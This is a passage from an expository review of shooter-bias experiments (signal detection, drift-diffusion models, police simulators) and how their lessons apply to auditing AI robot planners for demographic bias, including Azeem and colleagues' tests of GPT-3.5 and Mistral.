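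The police students were more accurate than the civilians in both experiments that included them, but the two groups did not differ significantly in bias. *Police officers' prejudice and distrust towards racialized groups* (Stelter, Essien and colleagues, 2026) tested 208 police officers and 237 civilians with new photographs and an 850-millisecond time limit. Both groups showed bias, and the gap in criterion was almost identical (0.07 for police and 0.06 for civilians).

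The effects were smaller this time. The effect size d_z is the average difference divided by the standard deviation of the players' individual differences. For armed targets, d_z was 0.34 for speed and 0.23 for errors, compared with 0.46 for both in the second of the earlier experiments.

Police in both countries have therefore shown bias in speed. Sadler, Correll and colleagues also found it in American officers and students when the targets came from several ethnic groups (*The World Is Not Black and White*). In Germany, officers did not have less biased criteria than civilians. But the German experiments involved a different stereotype and different police training, so we can't conclude from them that the same is true of American police.

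### Equal false alarms can hide a biased threshold

In *Pulling away from the trigger* (Burd, Burrow and Guyll, 2024), 521 people at two American universities played with a limit of 630 milliseconds. They shot 87% of the armed Black men and 83% of the armed white men, but about 15% of the unarmed men of each race. Bias can therefore appear under the shorter limit, which is another reason to doubt that the limit alone explains the first German result.

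Someone who looked only at the wrongful shootings would conclude that race made no difference. Yet the players' criterion was lower for Black targets (−0.04) than for white ones (0.03). They were also better at telling guns from harmless objects when the target was Black, with a d′ of 2.22 against 1.99. Rearranging the formulas for d′ and c shows how these two differences combine:

z(H) = d′/2 − c

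z(F) = −d′/2 − c

A lower criterion raises both hits and false alarms, while a higher sensitivity raises hits and lowers false alarms. For Black targets, both differences increased hits, but their effects on false alarms nearly cancelled out. This experiment's averages imply false-alarm rates of about 14% for Black men and 15% for white men. If sensitivity had been 1.99 for both, the same criteria would have produced rates of about 17% for Black men and 15% for white men.

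Sensitivity was also higher for Arab targets in all three of the earlier German experiments. This might be because guns were easier to see in the photographs of Arab targets. Wrongful shootings did not differ significantly in any of the five later experiments below that reported them separately.

| Experiment | Time limit | Armed Black or Arab men shot faster? | Lower criterion for Black or Arab men? | More unarmed Black or Arab men shot? |
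|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correll and colleagues, Denver civilians | 850 ms | Yes | Yes | Not reported separately |
| Correll and colleagues, officers from 14 states | 850 ms | Yes | No | Not reported separately |
| Stelter and colleagues, first experiment | 630 ms | No | No | No |
| Stelter and colleagues, second experiment | 850 ms | Yes | Yes | No |
| Stelter and colleagues, online experiment | 850 ms | Yes | Yes | No |
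| Burd and colleagues | 630 ms | Yes | Yes | No |
| Stelter and colleagues, 2026 | 850 ms | Yes | Yes | No |

The original experiment found significantly more wrongful shootings of Black men, but only when the six error-prone pictures were left out. Most people associate shooter bias with this result, but it has been harder to repeat than the differences in speed and criterion.

The same cancellation could happen in the guard robot. Suppose its camera works better for group B than for group A, but it detains people from B on weaker evidence. The false-alarm rates might match, so the robot would pass a test that measured only wrongful detentions. A software update that improved its vision for A could then reveal the lower threshold for B.

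### One person's score

The task can show a dependable average difference without showing which players are more biased. In the second German experiment, each player saw 20 pictures of each kind. If every player had the same bias and made errors on 5% to 10% of the pictures, luck alone would still make the gap between their two criteria vary across players, with a standard deviation of roughly 0.31 to 0.37. The standard deviation in the experiment was 0.30, so nearly all the variation between players could be noise.

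Noisy scores may be why researchers have struggled to connect shooter bias with people's beliefs. In 2002, the correlation between bias and awareness of the violent stereotype was 0.37. Five years later, the correlations between awareness and bias in speed were between 0.02 and 0.09 in the three groups Correll and colleagues tested. Stelter and colleagues found no relationship between shooter bias and stereotypes, prejudice or contact with Muslims in their first two experiments. As they point out, noisy scores can hide a real relationship, so stereotypes may still contribute to the average bias.

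Noise also weakens a conclusion from the 2026 police study. The bias scores formed a roughly bell-shaped distribution, which Stelter and colleagues took as a sign that bias was not limited to a few officers. They may be right, but scores this noisy could look bell-shaped even if a minority of officers accounted for much of the bias.

Researchers can also check individual scores by seeing whether the same people score high on different tasks. Laukenmann and Calanchini (2025), in *Towards a Process-level Understanding of Correspondence among Indirect Measures of Racial Threat*, gave 372 students three tasks with the same faces, objects and time limit. Two were simplified versions of the shooting task and Payne's weapon identification task. The third was the Implicit Association Test, in which people sort faces and objects using two keys. Black faces share a key with guns in some rounds and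 with tools in others. Researchers assume that people who sort better in the first arrangement associate Black men with guns.

The shooting task, the weapon task and the Implicit Association Test all showed racial bias in errors on average, but a person's score on one task only weakly predicted their score on another. Error-based scores on the shooting and weapon tasks correlated at only 0.18. The Implicit Association Test correlated at 0.06 with the weapon task and 0.02 with the shooting task, and neither correlation was significant. The shooting and weapon tasks showed no significant bias in speed, although speed had been the most consistent measure among American police.

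Laukenmann and Calanchini then used a model that separates accuracy from a tendency to answer "gun". A player identifies the object correctly with probability C. When that fails, the player answers "gun" with probability A. So the probability of correctly reporting a gun is C + (1 − C)A, and the probability of mistaking a tool for a gun is (1 − C)A. They measured racial bias as A for Black faces minus A for white faces.

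With this measure, the correlation between the shooting and weapon tasks rose to 0.38, with a wide plausible range of 0.09 to 0.66. The Implicit Association Test still had no clear relationship with either task. The correlations for C were higher, between 0.52 and 0.65 across the three tasks. A person's racial bias on one task is therefore a poor guide to their bias on another, even though people who are accurate on one task are likely to be accurate on the others.

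The test in which language models sort words under "black" or "white" resembles the Implicit Association Test. If the Implicit Association Test barely predicts how a person will do on the shooting task, auditors shouldn't assume that a model's word associations predict whom a robot will detain.

### Shooting at robots

In a version of the task from *Robots and Racism* (Bartneck, Yogeeswaran and colleagues, 2018), players saw pictures of armed and unarmed people and humanoid robots, with the robots coloured to look Black or white. Reaction times showed shooter bias against the dark robots as well as against Black people. Players were also willing to assign a race to the robots when asked.

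One objection was that the experiment had primed players to see the robots in terms of race. Addison, Bartneck and Yogeeswaran (2019), in *Robots Can Be More Than Black and White*, found that priming did not explain the bias, but that the bias disappeared when they added a brown robot. That makes it hard to conclude that people treat dark robots in general as they treat Black people.

The players in these experiments are people, and the robots are only pictures. The results bear on how people might treat robots of different colours, but they provide no evidence about whether a robot would treat Black and white people differently.

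The brown robot result suggests that the choice of groups in a test can matter. Laukenmann and Calanchini found something similar with the Implicit Association Test. Racial bias appeared when people sorted Black and white faces against each other, but not when they sorted each against a neutral outline. An auditor who compares only two groups should therefore be careful about applying the result to settings where the agent deals with many groups.

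### Rules for auditing an AI agent

An auditor should name the primary measure before running the test. With five independent measures and the usual 5% threshold for significance, the chance of at least one false positive is about 23%. The measures in the shooting task overlap, so the true figure is somewhat lower, but choosing among several time limits or sets of pictures would raise it.

Research on another bias shows that a repeated experiment can find an effect in different measures from the original. Earlier experiments suggested that people holding a gun are more likely to think that others are armed. *Wielding a gun increases judgments of others as holding guns* (Witt, Parnes and Tenhundfeld, 2020) repeated the test with 212 students, who held either a toy gun or a spatula. The effect appeared in reaction times and accuracy, but not in the signal detection measure of bias that the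 original researchers had reported. Whether this counts as a successful replication depends on which measure people chose to trust beforehand.

The right primary measure depends on the harm. For the guard robot, it could be the difference in false-alarm rates. If the auditor wants to know whether the robot acts on less evidence against one group, the criterion is a better choice. Response time has been one of the more dependable measures in people, but it is less useful for most AI agents because it can depend on how busy the server is or how much text the model writes. A self-driving car is an exception, since a delay in braking can injure someone.

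The auditor should then report every measure, including those that show no difference. In Burd and colleagues' experiment, some players first wrote about their values or their purpose in life. These players shot 15% of unarmed men, compared with 17% in the control group, but the writing had no significant effect on d′ or c. Reporting only the first result would make the writing exercise look more dependable than it is.

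Varying the test conditions, preferably one at a time, is also important. The German researchers changed the time limit, the faces and the balance of pictures together, so they couldn't tell which change mattered. An auditor could start with the settings the robot will use in the lobby, then change only how long the model may reason, only the photographs or only the wording. Singh and colleagues' result is a reason to vary the workload too. A robot that treats visitors equally when it has one camera to watch might not do so while also navigating and answering questions.

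The proportion of dangerous cases is also worth varying. *The Impact of Gun Prevalence and Background Race on Racial Bias* reports that racial bias generally increased in an experiment as guns became rarer, with faster hits and fewer misses for Black targets, while false alarms generally fell. Most people without badges in a real lobby will be employees, so a test in which half are intruders could give the wrong estimate of bias. But changing the proportion will only affect an agent that can notice it. If the model sees each visitor in a separate conversation, with no memory of the others, the auditor would have to state in the prompt how common intruders are.

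Finally, a score applies to the whole system that the auditor tested, on those scenarios, and shouldn't be treated as a permanent trait of the model. The students' criterion bias disappeared with practice and returned within two days. An AI model doesn't get tired or forget its practice in the same way, but a new prompt, a different camera or a software update can change what it does.

An auditor can check whether a ranking of models is reliable by randomly splitting the scenarios in half and scoring every model on each half. If the model with the smallest disparity in one half has one of the largest in the other, the ranking is mostly noise, and the auditor needs more scenarios before recommending a model.

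## Shooting decisions with realistic context

People doing the shooting task know nothing about a man until he appears on the screen, and then have less than a second to decide whether to shoot. A police officer has often heard a description of the suspect on the radio, can watch how he behaves and may already have spoken to him. Psychologists disagree about whether the racial bias they measure in the task would also appear under those conditions. Some have added information to the task, and others have put officers in life-sized simulators. Several of these studies use the drift-diffusion model, which combines response times with errors to estimate how race affects a decision.

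### The drift-diffusion model

In this model, a player gathers evidence until there is enough to act. The evidence moves between an upper boundary for "shoot" and a lower boundary for "don't shoot", and the first one it reaches determines the response. A gun pushes the evidence up on average and a phone pushes it down, but noise sometimes carries it to the wrong boundary. The model has four parts, and race could affect any of them.

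The starting point, w, is the level of evidence before the player has processed the object, as a fraction of the distance between the boundaries. At 0.5, the player favours neither response. Players predisposed to shoot Black men would start closer to "shoot" when the man was Black.

The drift rate, v, describes how fast evidence accumulates on average, and in which direction. It is positive when the evidence favors shooting and negative when it favors holding fire. Racial bias in the drift rate would mean that players treat a gun as stronger evidence for shooting when a Black man holds it, or a phone as weaker evidence for holding fire.

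The distance between the boundaries, a, is the amount of evidence a player gathers before responding. Wider boundaries make decisions slower and more accurate. Players might rush their decisions about Black men, which would narrow the boundaries, or take extra care, which would widen them.

Non-decision time covers everything else, mainly seeing the picture and pressing the button. If race affected only this part, players might decide equally fast but press "shoot" more quickly when the man was Black.

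Henrich and Klauer (2026), in *Modeling truncated and censored data with the diffusion model in Stan*, give a formula for the chance of reaching one boundary before the other. In a slightly simpler form, it is:

P(shoot) = (1 − e^(−2vaw)) / (1 − e^(−2va))

Suppose the boundaries are 1.2 apart, the starting point is 0.5, and the drift rate is 2.5 for guns and −2.5 for harmless objects, with the noise scaled to a standard deviation of 1 after one second. The table shows what happens when one part changes. The times exclude non-decision time.

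| Change | Unarmed men shot | Armed men spared | Time for correct shots | Time for correct decisions to hold fire | Time for wrongful shots |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 4.7% | 4.7% | 217 ms | 217 ms | 217 ms |
| Starting point raised to 0.55 | 6.5% | 3.4% | 198 ms | 235 ms | 198 ms |
| Both drift rates raised by 0.3 | 6.7% | 3.4% | 200 ms | 236 ms | 236 ms |
| Boundaries widened to 1.4 | 2.9% | 2.9% | 264 ms | 264 ms | 264 ms |

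A biased starting point and a biased drift rate produce nearly the same errors, so a signal detection analysis would give a lower criterion in both cases. They also have almost the same effect on the speed of correct responses. They differ in the speed of wrongful shots, which are fast when the starting point is biased, because less evidence is needed to reach the threshold for shooting, and slow when the drift rate is biased.

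This makes the model hard to apply to the shooting task, since a player who sees 25 unarmed men of each race may wrongly shoot only two or three of them. Researchers often combine information across players to get usable estimates. Time limits also remove the slowest responses from the data. Henrich and Klauer warn that this can seriously distort the results, and that many researchers fit the model as if no responses were missing.

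### Where race enters the decision

*Stereotypic Vision* (Correll, Wittenbrink and colleagues, 2015) applied the model to the 45 Denver civilians who played with a limit of 630 milliseconds. The drift rate towards shooting was higher for armed Black men (3.20) than for armed white men (2.62). The drift rate towards holding fire was lower for unarmed Black men (1.34) than for unarmed white men (1.86), although this difference was not statistically significant on its own. Race had no significant effect on the starting point or non-decision time.

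Pleskac, Cesario and Johnson (2017), in *How race affects evidence accumulation during the decision to shoot*, fitted the model to four experiments with a total of 318 white students. Players did not start closer to "shoot" for Black men in any of them, and in one they started further away. Race affected the drift rate in all four, but only for armed men in two, only for unarmed men in another, and for both in the largest of the experiments for which the researchers collected the data themselves.

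In the four experiments combined, the drift rate for armed men was 0.19 higher if the man was Black, with a plausible range of 0.01 to 0.39. For unarmed men, the difference was 0.13, with a range of −0.05 to 0.32. The evidence that race affects the drift rate is fairly consistent, but the size of the effect is uncertain. The evidence is also weaker for unarmed men, and wrongly shooting them is the error that causes the most concern.

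The boundaries were also slightly further apart for Black men, which means players gathered more evidence before deciding. Pleskac and colleagues suggest that players may have been trying to control their prejudice. This extra care would reduce errors of both kinds, which could help explain why several experiments found higher sensitivity for Black targets and why the difference in wrongful shootings has been hard to repeat.

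In one experiment, the researchers blurred some of the objects. Players missed more guns when the objects were blurred (13% instead of 9%), but they also shot fewer unarmed men (10% instead of 12%). In a signal detection analysis, blurring therefore changed the criterion (how readily players shot) and had no clear effect on sensitivity (how well they told guns from other objects). Someone testing a robot could misread a similar result and lower the robot's threshold for acting when the problem was a blurry camera.

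#### Does race change what people see?

Correll and colleagues think that stereotypes change how people perceive the object. In their second experiment, an eye tracker recorded where 39 students were looking when they responded. On average, the students were looking 2.03 degrees away from the gun when the armed man was Black and 1.41 degrees away when he was white. They therefore saw the gun less sharply when they decided to shoot Black men, as the theory predicts.

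People looked less closely at a harmless object in a Black man's hand (2.11 degrees away) than at one in a white man's hand (1.78 degrees). The theory predicts the opposite, because a harmless object in a Black man's hand conflicts with the stereotype. The combined pattern was statistically significant in the predicted direction, but some of it may have a simpler cause. As Correll and colleagues point out, Black faces tend to hold people's attention, which could keep their eyes away from the object.

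The third experiment showed each man for only 175 milliseconds. The 54 players in the analysis had to respond quickly, then could answer again with no time limit. They made fewer mistakes the second time, but they still wrongly shot more Black men than white men and wrongly spared more white men. When Payne and colleagues tried this in 2005 with the weapon identification task, the second answers were almost perfect and showed no racial bias. The objects in Payne's study were large and appeared on a plain background, whereas Correll's were small and part of a busy scene.

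Extra time therefore seems to remove the bias when players have seen the object clearly, but not when they haven't. This means that pressing the wrong button in a hurry can't explain all of the bias. But it doesn't prove that players saw a gun, since those who hadn't made out the object might have guessed and let race influence the guess.

Rewards can change drift rates, which is another reason to be careful about equating drift with perception. Johnson, Cesario and Pleskac (2018), in *How Prior Information and Police Experience Impact Decisions to Shoot*, had 102 students play under two sets of rewards, one favouring shooting and the other favouring restraint. The starting point was closer to "shoot" when the rewards favoured shooting, as expected, but the drift rates changed even more. Rewards don't alter the pictures, so a difference in drift rate can reflect how people use what they see.

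Pleskac and colleagues accept that players might treat race itself as evidence, or might apply a lower standard when judging whether a Black man's object looks like a gun. Their data could not distinguish between these explanations. The drift-diffusion model makes a general readiness to shoot Black men look unlikely, at least among students, but much of the question that hits and false alarms could not answer remains open.

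### Adding a dispatcher's message

In November 2014, a police officer went to a call about a Black male on a swing who was pointing a gun at people. The officer shot Tamir Rice, a 12-year-old with an airsoft pistol, within seconds of arriving. Johnson and colleagues use the case to show that a dispatcher's message might affect an officer's decision independently of race.

They estimate from a newspaper database that dispatchers gave officers some information in 64% of police shootings. The information included the suspect's race in 29% of shootings and whether he was armed in 55%. To imitate this, they showed players a message for two seconds at the start of each round. The message always gave the man's race correctly ("The suspect is a Black male"). In half of the rounds it also said that he was armed, which was true 75% of the time.

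The main test involved 118 students, who played both with and without these messages. Without them, the students shot 23% of unarmed Black men and 18% of unarmed white men, and were slightly more likely to spare armed white men than armed Black men. With the messages, the racial bias disappeared. The change in bias was highly significant, and the model showed no bias in drift rates even when the message gave only the man's race.

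It isn't obvious why hearing a man's race should make people less biased by it. Johnson and colleagues suggest that two seconds gave players time to control the stereotype, whereas Payne's players had only a fifth of a second between the face and the object. Repeated messages about race may also have made the students realise what the experiment was about.

The evidence about police officers is much weaker. Half of 100 officers, chosen at random, played with messages and the rest without. Neither half showed significant racial bias in errors, so the messages had no bias in behaviour to remove. Officers without messages did start slightly closer to "shoot" for Black men, by 0.03 on the scale from 0 to 1. Johnson and colleagues found no such bias in officers who received messages, and concluded that the messages had eliminated it. But when the message mentioned a weapon, the plausible range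 for the bias was wide enough to include the 0.03 found without messages.

The officers' results also show why it helps to separate the parts of a decision. In an earlier experiment in the same paper, 51 officers responded 53 milliseconds more slowly than students, even though they gathered evidence faster. Their estimated non-decision time was 66 milliseconds longer, perhaps because they were older and pressed the buttons more slowly.

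False reports of a weapon had a larger effect than race. Students wrongly shot 29% of unarmed men after a dispatcher reported that the man was armed, compared with 19% when the dispatcher's message did not mention a weapon. For officers, the figures were 22% and 13%. In the experiment, false reports were equally common for Black and white men. If real callers more often mistake a Black man's phone for a gun, dispatchers' messages could create a racial disparity even among officers who respond to every message the same way.

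### Police simulators

In a police simulator, an officer faces a life-sized video of an encounter such as a traffic stop. The officer can talk to the people in the video and fire a modified handgun that recoils. *What can experimental studies of bias tell us about real-world group disparities?* (Cesario, 2022) argues that simulators are useful mainly because they restore information. Officers can see how an encounter develops and what the suspect does before they have to decide whether to shoot.

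In simulator studies published between 2013 and 2016, James, Vila and colleagues found that officers were slower to shoot Black suspects than white ones. This is the opposite of the usual result in the button-pressing game. Officers may be especially cautious about shooting Black people because of the possible consequences, or they may have been careful because they knew researchers were watching.

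Cesario also describes a count of the racial comparisons in all such studies, in which only about 5% showed bias against Black suspects and almost 40% showed bias against white ones. If there were no bias, about 2.5% of comparisons would reach the usual threshold for significance in each direction, so the 40% is hard to attribute to chance. However, several comparisons can come from the same officers and videos, and a count doesn't measure how large the differences were. Many simulator studies also rely heavily on scenarios in which shooting is justified, which may lead officers to expect a threat more often than they would on patrol.

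A much larger study has since found bias against Black suspects. In *Modeling police officers' deadly force decisions in an immersive shooting simulator*, Pleskac, Cesario and colleagues (2025) studied 659 Milwaukee police officers. The scenarios included daytime and nighttime traffic stops, each with one version in which the driver complied and one in which he did not. Officers were more likely to shoot unarmed Black suspects than unarmed white ones, but only when the suspects were not antagonistic.

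A critical review on the blog Replication Index, written with ChatGPT, puts the ratio at about 1.5, with a range of roughly 1.0 to 2.0, so the true difference could be anything from almost none to a doubling. The review also objects that the data dated from 2017, and that some of the researchers had since published papers playing down racial bias in police shootings without mentioning these data.

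Race may matter more in calm encounters because the officer has less other information to use. If a suspect is shouting and refusing orders, his behaviour may influence the officer so strongly that race adds little. But if a calm driver suddenly takes something from his pocket, the officer has to interpret an ambiguous movement. The modelling fits this explanation, since race affected how officers gathered evidence and not how inclined they were to shoot at the outset.

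That result conflicts with the earlier experiment by Johnson and colleagues, in which race affected only the officers' starting point. The Milwaukee study deserves more weight because it was far larger and more realistic. But because the two studies disagree, we can't yet say with confidence how race affects a police officer's decision.

### Cesario's objection

Cesario, who helped run both the dispatch experiments and the Milwaukee study, thinks psychologists should stop using experiments like the shooting task to explain why outcomes differ between groups. He makes three criticisms, which apply equally to experiments on hiring and school discipline.

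His first criticism is that the experiments leave out information. A player sees a man and an object, but doesn't know why the police were called, what the man has done so far or whether other officers are present. Real decision-makers might rely on this information and ignore race, but without it players have little except race to go on. Cesario's main example is the dispatch experiment, in which one added message eliminated the students' bias.

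He also argues that experiments leave out other factors that affect outcomes, such as how often members of each group meet the police and in what circumstances. Suppose that officers wrongly shoot one person in every 100,000 encounters, whatever the person's race. If Black people have twice as many encounters per head, they will be wrongly shot twice as often per head. A laboratory test could correctly show no bias in the decision to shoot even though this disparity exists. It could also show a bias that accounts for only a small part of the disparity.

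Finally, the bias may depend on conditions (Cesario calls them "contingencies") that are rare in real life. The game requires people to identify a small object in under a second, just after they first see the person's race. Cesario estimates that American police kill about 30 people a year after mistaking a harmless object for a weapon. Police have more than 75 million contacts with the public each year, so this happens in fewer than one in a million contacts.

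That last comparison is misleading, because in most police contacts nobody produces an object that an officer could mistake for a gun. The relevant error rate is for encounters in which somebody does, and it must be far higher. Cesario grants that rare mistakes can be very important, but argues that we can't learn much from them about police shootings in general, most of which involve armed people.

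#### Could context make bias worse?

Jasperse, Stillerman and Amodio (2022), in *Missing context from experimental studies amplifies, rather than negates, racial bias*, agree that the experiments leave out important context, but expect that context to increase racial disparities. They point to biases in individuals, institutions and society. For example, a police force might patrol Black neighbourhoods more heavily, giving its officers more opportunities to make mistakes there. Other psychologists replied that researchers should keep running experiments but combine them with field studies.

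In his article, Cesario allows for some of this by limiting his argument to the final decision and saying that bias may enter earlier, such as when officers choose whom to stop. The disagreement is partly about which question to ask. Researchers need to hold everything except race constant to learn whether an officer would have treated a white man differently in the same situation. They also need to study how people get into those situations if they want to explain why police kill more Black people per head.

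Cesario seems right that a score from the shooting task can't predict the number of wrongful shootings, or the share of a real disparity that comes from biased decisions. But his stronger suggestion, that bias may vanish once decision-makers have realistic information, looks less convincing after the Milwaukee study. The trained officers in that study watched whole encounters unfold and still made more mistakes with Black suspects in some of them. Context can evidently reduce bias or leave it in place, so its effect has to be tested.

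### Context in tests of AI agents

External validity, the extent to which a test result holds outside the test, is in some ways easier to achieve with AI agents than with human subjects. An auditor can test the same system that a company will install, while psychologists may have to use students in place of police officers. The auditor can also copy most of the information that the system will receive. If the guard robot's planner uses camera images, a visitor list and a log of recent events, the auditor can take all three from a real lobby and change only the identity cue.

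The tester should vary the context systematically, rather than use one realistic background in every scenario, and measure the disparity in each context. For the guard robot, the visitor could be calm or argumentative, and the security desk could have issued an alert or not. Each combination needs intruders and employees from every group so the tester can count hits and false alarms.

Suppose the robot wrongly detains 5% of calm employees from group A and 15% from group B, but 30% of argumentative employees from both groups. If 80% of the employees in the test are argumentative, the overall rates are 25% for A and 27% for B, and the robot looks almost fair. If 90% of employees in the real lobby are calm, the rates will be 7.5% and 16.5%. The auditor should publish the results for each context, then weight them by how common each context is where the robot will work.

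To conclude that a disparity exists only in calm encounters, the auditor has to compare the disparity in calm encounters directly with the disparity in other encounters. This takes more data than measuring either one. If each disparity has a standard error of 5 percentage points, the difference between them has a standard error of about 7.

Alerts need particular care because they may come from another biased system or person. Suppose the robot wrongly detains 10% of employees who have no alert and 40% of those who have a false one, regardless of group. If false alerts affect 5% of employees from A and 20% from B, the robot wrongly detains 11.5% of A and 16% of B. A matched set that gives both groups the same alerts would show no disparity. That result is right for the robot's own decision, but the company also needs to test the source of the alerts.

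#### Models of the decision process

The drift-diffusion model is unsuitable for most planners built on language models, because their response times depend little on how difficult the decision is. A language model that gives a one-word answer may do about as much computation for an obvious intruder as for a doubtful one. A researcher could still fit the drift-diffusion model's four parameters to the response times, but would have no reason to interpret the results as a starting point or a drift rate.

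A tester can study similar questions by controlling when the planner receives information. The tester could show it only the visitor's name at first, then one camera image at a time, and record the probability it gives to "detain" at each step. A difference between groups before any image appears would resemble a biased starting point. Suppose instead that the probability starts at 10% for both names, but after the same picture of a man with a laptop bag, it rises to 20% for one name and 35% for the other. The name has then changed the effect of the picture, which would resemble a biased drift rate.

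The drift-diffusion model may suit some agents that gather evidence over time, such as a car that updates its estimate of a hazard with every video frame and brakes once the estimate is high enough. Researchers would first need to check that each part of the model responds as expected. For instance, dimming the lights should lower the drift rate, and requiring a higher estimate before braking should increase the distance to the boundary. Such checks can give surprising results even with people. When Johnson and colleagues told students and officers that a man was armed, the estimated starting point moved away from "shoot".

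## Written scenarios in which a model chooses a robot's action

An auditor can test a robot's planner without a robot by writing a short description of a task and a person, changing the words that identify the person, and recording which action the language model chooses. Azeem and colleagues did this with 16 prompts and about 80 labels for gender, ethnicity, nationality, religion, disability and age. They released the study in 2024, and the *International Journal of Social Robotics* published it in November 2025.

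### Scoring a choice by its probability

Nine of the prompts describe one person. The robot has to choose a facial expression (in two prompts, with different lists of options), decide how far away to stand, guess how far away the person would like it to stand, or rate the person's security risk, rescue priority or trustworthiness as a workmate. In two cleaning prompts, it estimates how clean the person wants their house or how dirty their office will be. In the other seven prompts, the robot chooses which of two people should carry a heavy box, cook dinner, do laundry, serve coffee or take notes, or which should get help with luggage in a hotel or hear a talk in a museum.

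Azeem and colleagues looked up the probability that the model gave to each permitted ending of a prompt, instead of asking it to write an answer. One version of the security prompt ends "I judge the risk level of a Black person to be", and the permitted endings are "low", "medium" and "high". The most probable ending counts as the robot's choice. This is the language-model half of SayCan. They left out the other half, the chance that the robot can complete the action, because they assumed that it could carry out every option equally well.

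A single pass through the model gives these probabilities exactly for a given wording, so there is no need to repeat the question. But each task had only one wording, so the results don't show whether a small gap between two groups would persist with a different one.

When a prompt names two people, the model may favour whoever comes first. Azeem and colleagues therefore ran each pair in both orders and averaged the results:

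P(choose A) = ½ [p(A | A named first) + p(A | B named first)]

Suppose a model picks a woman over a man with probability 0.7 when the prompt names her first and 0.4 when it names her second. The average is 0.55, a slight preference for the woman once the effect of order is removed. But a working robot sees only one order for each decision, so it would tend to ask whoever is named first. If its software listed men first more often, the robot would show a disparity that does not appear in the average.

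The method also ignores answers that are not on the list. If a model gave "high" a probability of 0.03, "low" 0.02, and ways of declining to judge the other 0.95, the method would record "high". Developers now train models to decline many such questions, so a tester should report how much probability falls outside the listed answers.

### What the two models chose

The discrimination tests covered two models: OpenAI's text-davinci-003, a version of GPT-3.5, and Mistral 7B v0.1, a small open model.

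Mistral assigned an average probability of about 0.4 to rating a person a "high" security risk. The probability was at least 0.7 for Palestinian, Muslim and Middle-Eastern people, and at least 0.5 for several other groups, including Black, Arab, Romani, Jewish and deaf people and trans women. It was lowest for Japanese, British and European people. GPT-3.5 assigned the "high" rating a probability near zero for almost every group except Iraqi people (about 0.5) and adults (about 0.35).

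In the rescue task, both models tended to put socially dominant groups last. GPT-3.5 assigned a probability of at least 0.7 to "low" priority for white, atheist and able-bodied people, among others. Azeem and colleagues consider most of this defensible, because disasters hit disabled people and ethnic minorities harder. But the prompt included no information about anyone's injuries or surroundings, so the models ranked people only by their identity labels.

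Some choices depended on tiny differences in probability. Mistral gave "low" trust a probability of about 0.35 for almost every label, close to the one third it would get if all three answers were equally likely. Among the ethnic labels, "low" was the most probable answer only for Black, Brown and African American. A robot that always takes the most probable answer would assign low trust to people with these labels because of a difference that a small change in wording might reverse.

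The next table shows whom the models chose when the prompt named two people. Each number is the probability of choosing the first group minus the probability of choosing the second, averaged over many pairs of labels. A positive number means the model favoured the first group.

| Task | GPT-3.5: men − women | GPT-3.5: white − other | GPT-3.5: nondisabled − disabled | Mistral: men − women | Mistral: white − other | Mistral: nondisabled − disabled |
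|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Carry a heavy box | 0.32 | 0.19 | 0.98 | −0.14 | −0.33 | −0.33 |
| Cook dinner | −0.11 | −0.38 | 0.67 | −0.12 | −0.32 | −0.35 |
| Do laundry | −0.42 | −0.14 | 0.66 | −0.13 | −0.31 | −0.25 |
| Serve coffee | 0.14 | −0.09 | 0.27 | −0.07 | −0.39 | −0.48 |
| Take notes | −0.14 | −0.10 | 0.30 | −0.05 | −0.32 | −0.40 |
| Receive help with luggage | −0.43 | 0.07 | −0.97 | −0.14 | −0.17 | −0.28 |
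| Hear a fact in a museum | −0.25 | −0.21 | −0.37 | −0.01 | −0.22 | 0.24 |

GPT-3.5 asked nondisabled people to do every job and offered disabled people help with their luggage. It did this for nearly every disability on the list, including ones that have no bearing on cooking or carrying. Its choices by gender are less tidy. It preferred women for laundry and men for serving coffee. (The paper's text says that it chose women for coffee, but the figures in its table point the other way.)

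Mistral's results are harder to interpret because it picked disabled people more often both to carry the heavy box and to receive help with their luggage. No single assumption about what disabled people can do would explain both choices. The model may have favoured certain words, much as some models tend to answer "No" whatever the question. A tester could check this by asking whom the robot should *not* choose, or by removing the task from the prompt.

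Averages can also hide large differences. GPT-3.5 favoured white hotel guests over Asian, Arab and Hispanic ones, and favoured Native American and Latino guests over white ones, but the average for white guests was 0.07, which looks like near-equality.

Azeem and colleagues also measured how evenly each model spread its harmful outputs across the labels, with 100% meaning perfectly evenly. Mistral scored at least 61% on every task, while GPT-3.5 scored 20% or less on several. By this measure GPT-3.5 looks more discriminatory, even though it gave harmful outputs less often. The score depends only on the relative sizes of the probabilities for different labels, so a model that gave "high risk" a probability of 0.02 for one group and zero for all the others would score very badly, even though the robot would never treat anyone as high-risk.

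### How old the models are

OpenAI released text-davinci-003 in November 2022 and withdrew it in January 2024, so nobody can repeat that half of the study. Mistral 7B dates from September 2023. In Carnegie Mellon University's announcement of the journal article, Lindahl (2025) reports that every tested model was prone to discrimination, and quotes Azeem as saying that popular language models are unsafe for general-purpose robots. However, the study tested only these two models for discrimination, and both were already out of date when the article appeared. The study is good evidence that planners can discriminate in this way, but it provides little evidence of how much today's planners do.

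No published audit appears to have run comparable robot tasks on the strongest models of late 2026. The closest is *Auditing LLM-Governed Social Robots with Culture-Specific Moral Gradients* (Ng and Kasneci, 2026), which tested GPT-4o, DeepSeek R1, Mistral Large and Gemini 2.0 Flash Lite, all from 2024 or early 2025. The models played robots that had to decide which of two sides to assist first, and made 57,600 choices in English, Chinese, Japanese and Spanish. The audit varied the number, age or social status of the people on each side, but not their race.

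The study mainly tested whether the models' choices followed known differences between countries, and found almost no relationship. The results also show that a model's preference can depend strongly on the setting. In one scenario, a robot could offer a rehabilitation session to either a chief executive or a homeless patient. GPT-4o chose the homeless patient all 100 times in 9 of the 16 combinations of language and prompting style. In another, the robot could rebook either a celebrity or an ordinary traveller first, and GPT-4o chose the celebrity all 100 times in 14 of the 16 combinations. Testing only one of these scenarios would have led an auditor to the wrong conclusion about how GPT-4o treats status.

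Ng and Kasneci always listed the larger, younger or higher-status side as option A. To check whether this mattered, they subtracted a fixed amount from every rate of choosing A and found that the ranking of countries barely changed. This check couldn't show whether it did, because subtracting the same amount from every rate doesn't change their ranking. Swapping the options, as Azeem and colleagues did, would have tested it. A preference for option A can't explain why GPT-4o chose the homeless patient, though, because that patient was option B.

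*Auditing demographic bias in AI-based emergency police dispatch* used somewhat newer models, including GPT-5.2 and Claude Sonnet 4.6, but to grade the urgency of calls rather than to choose a robot's actions.

### Caregivers, simulated people and game characters

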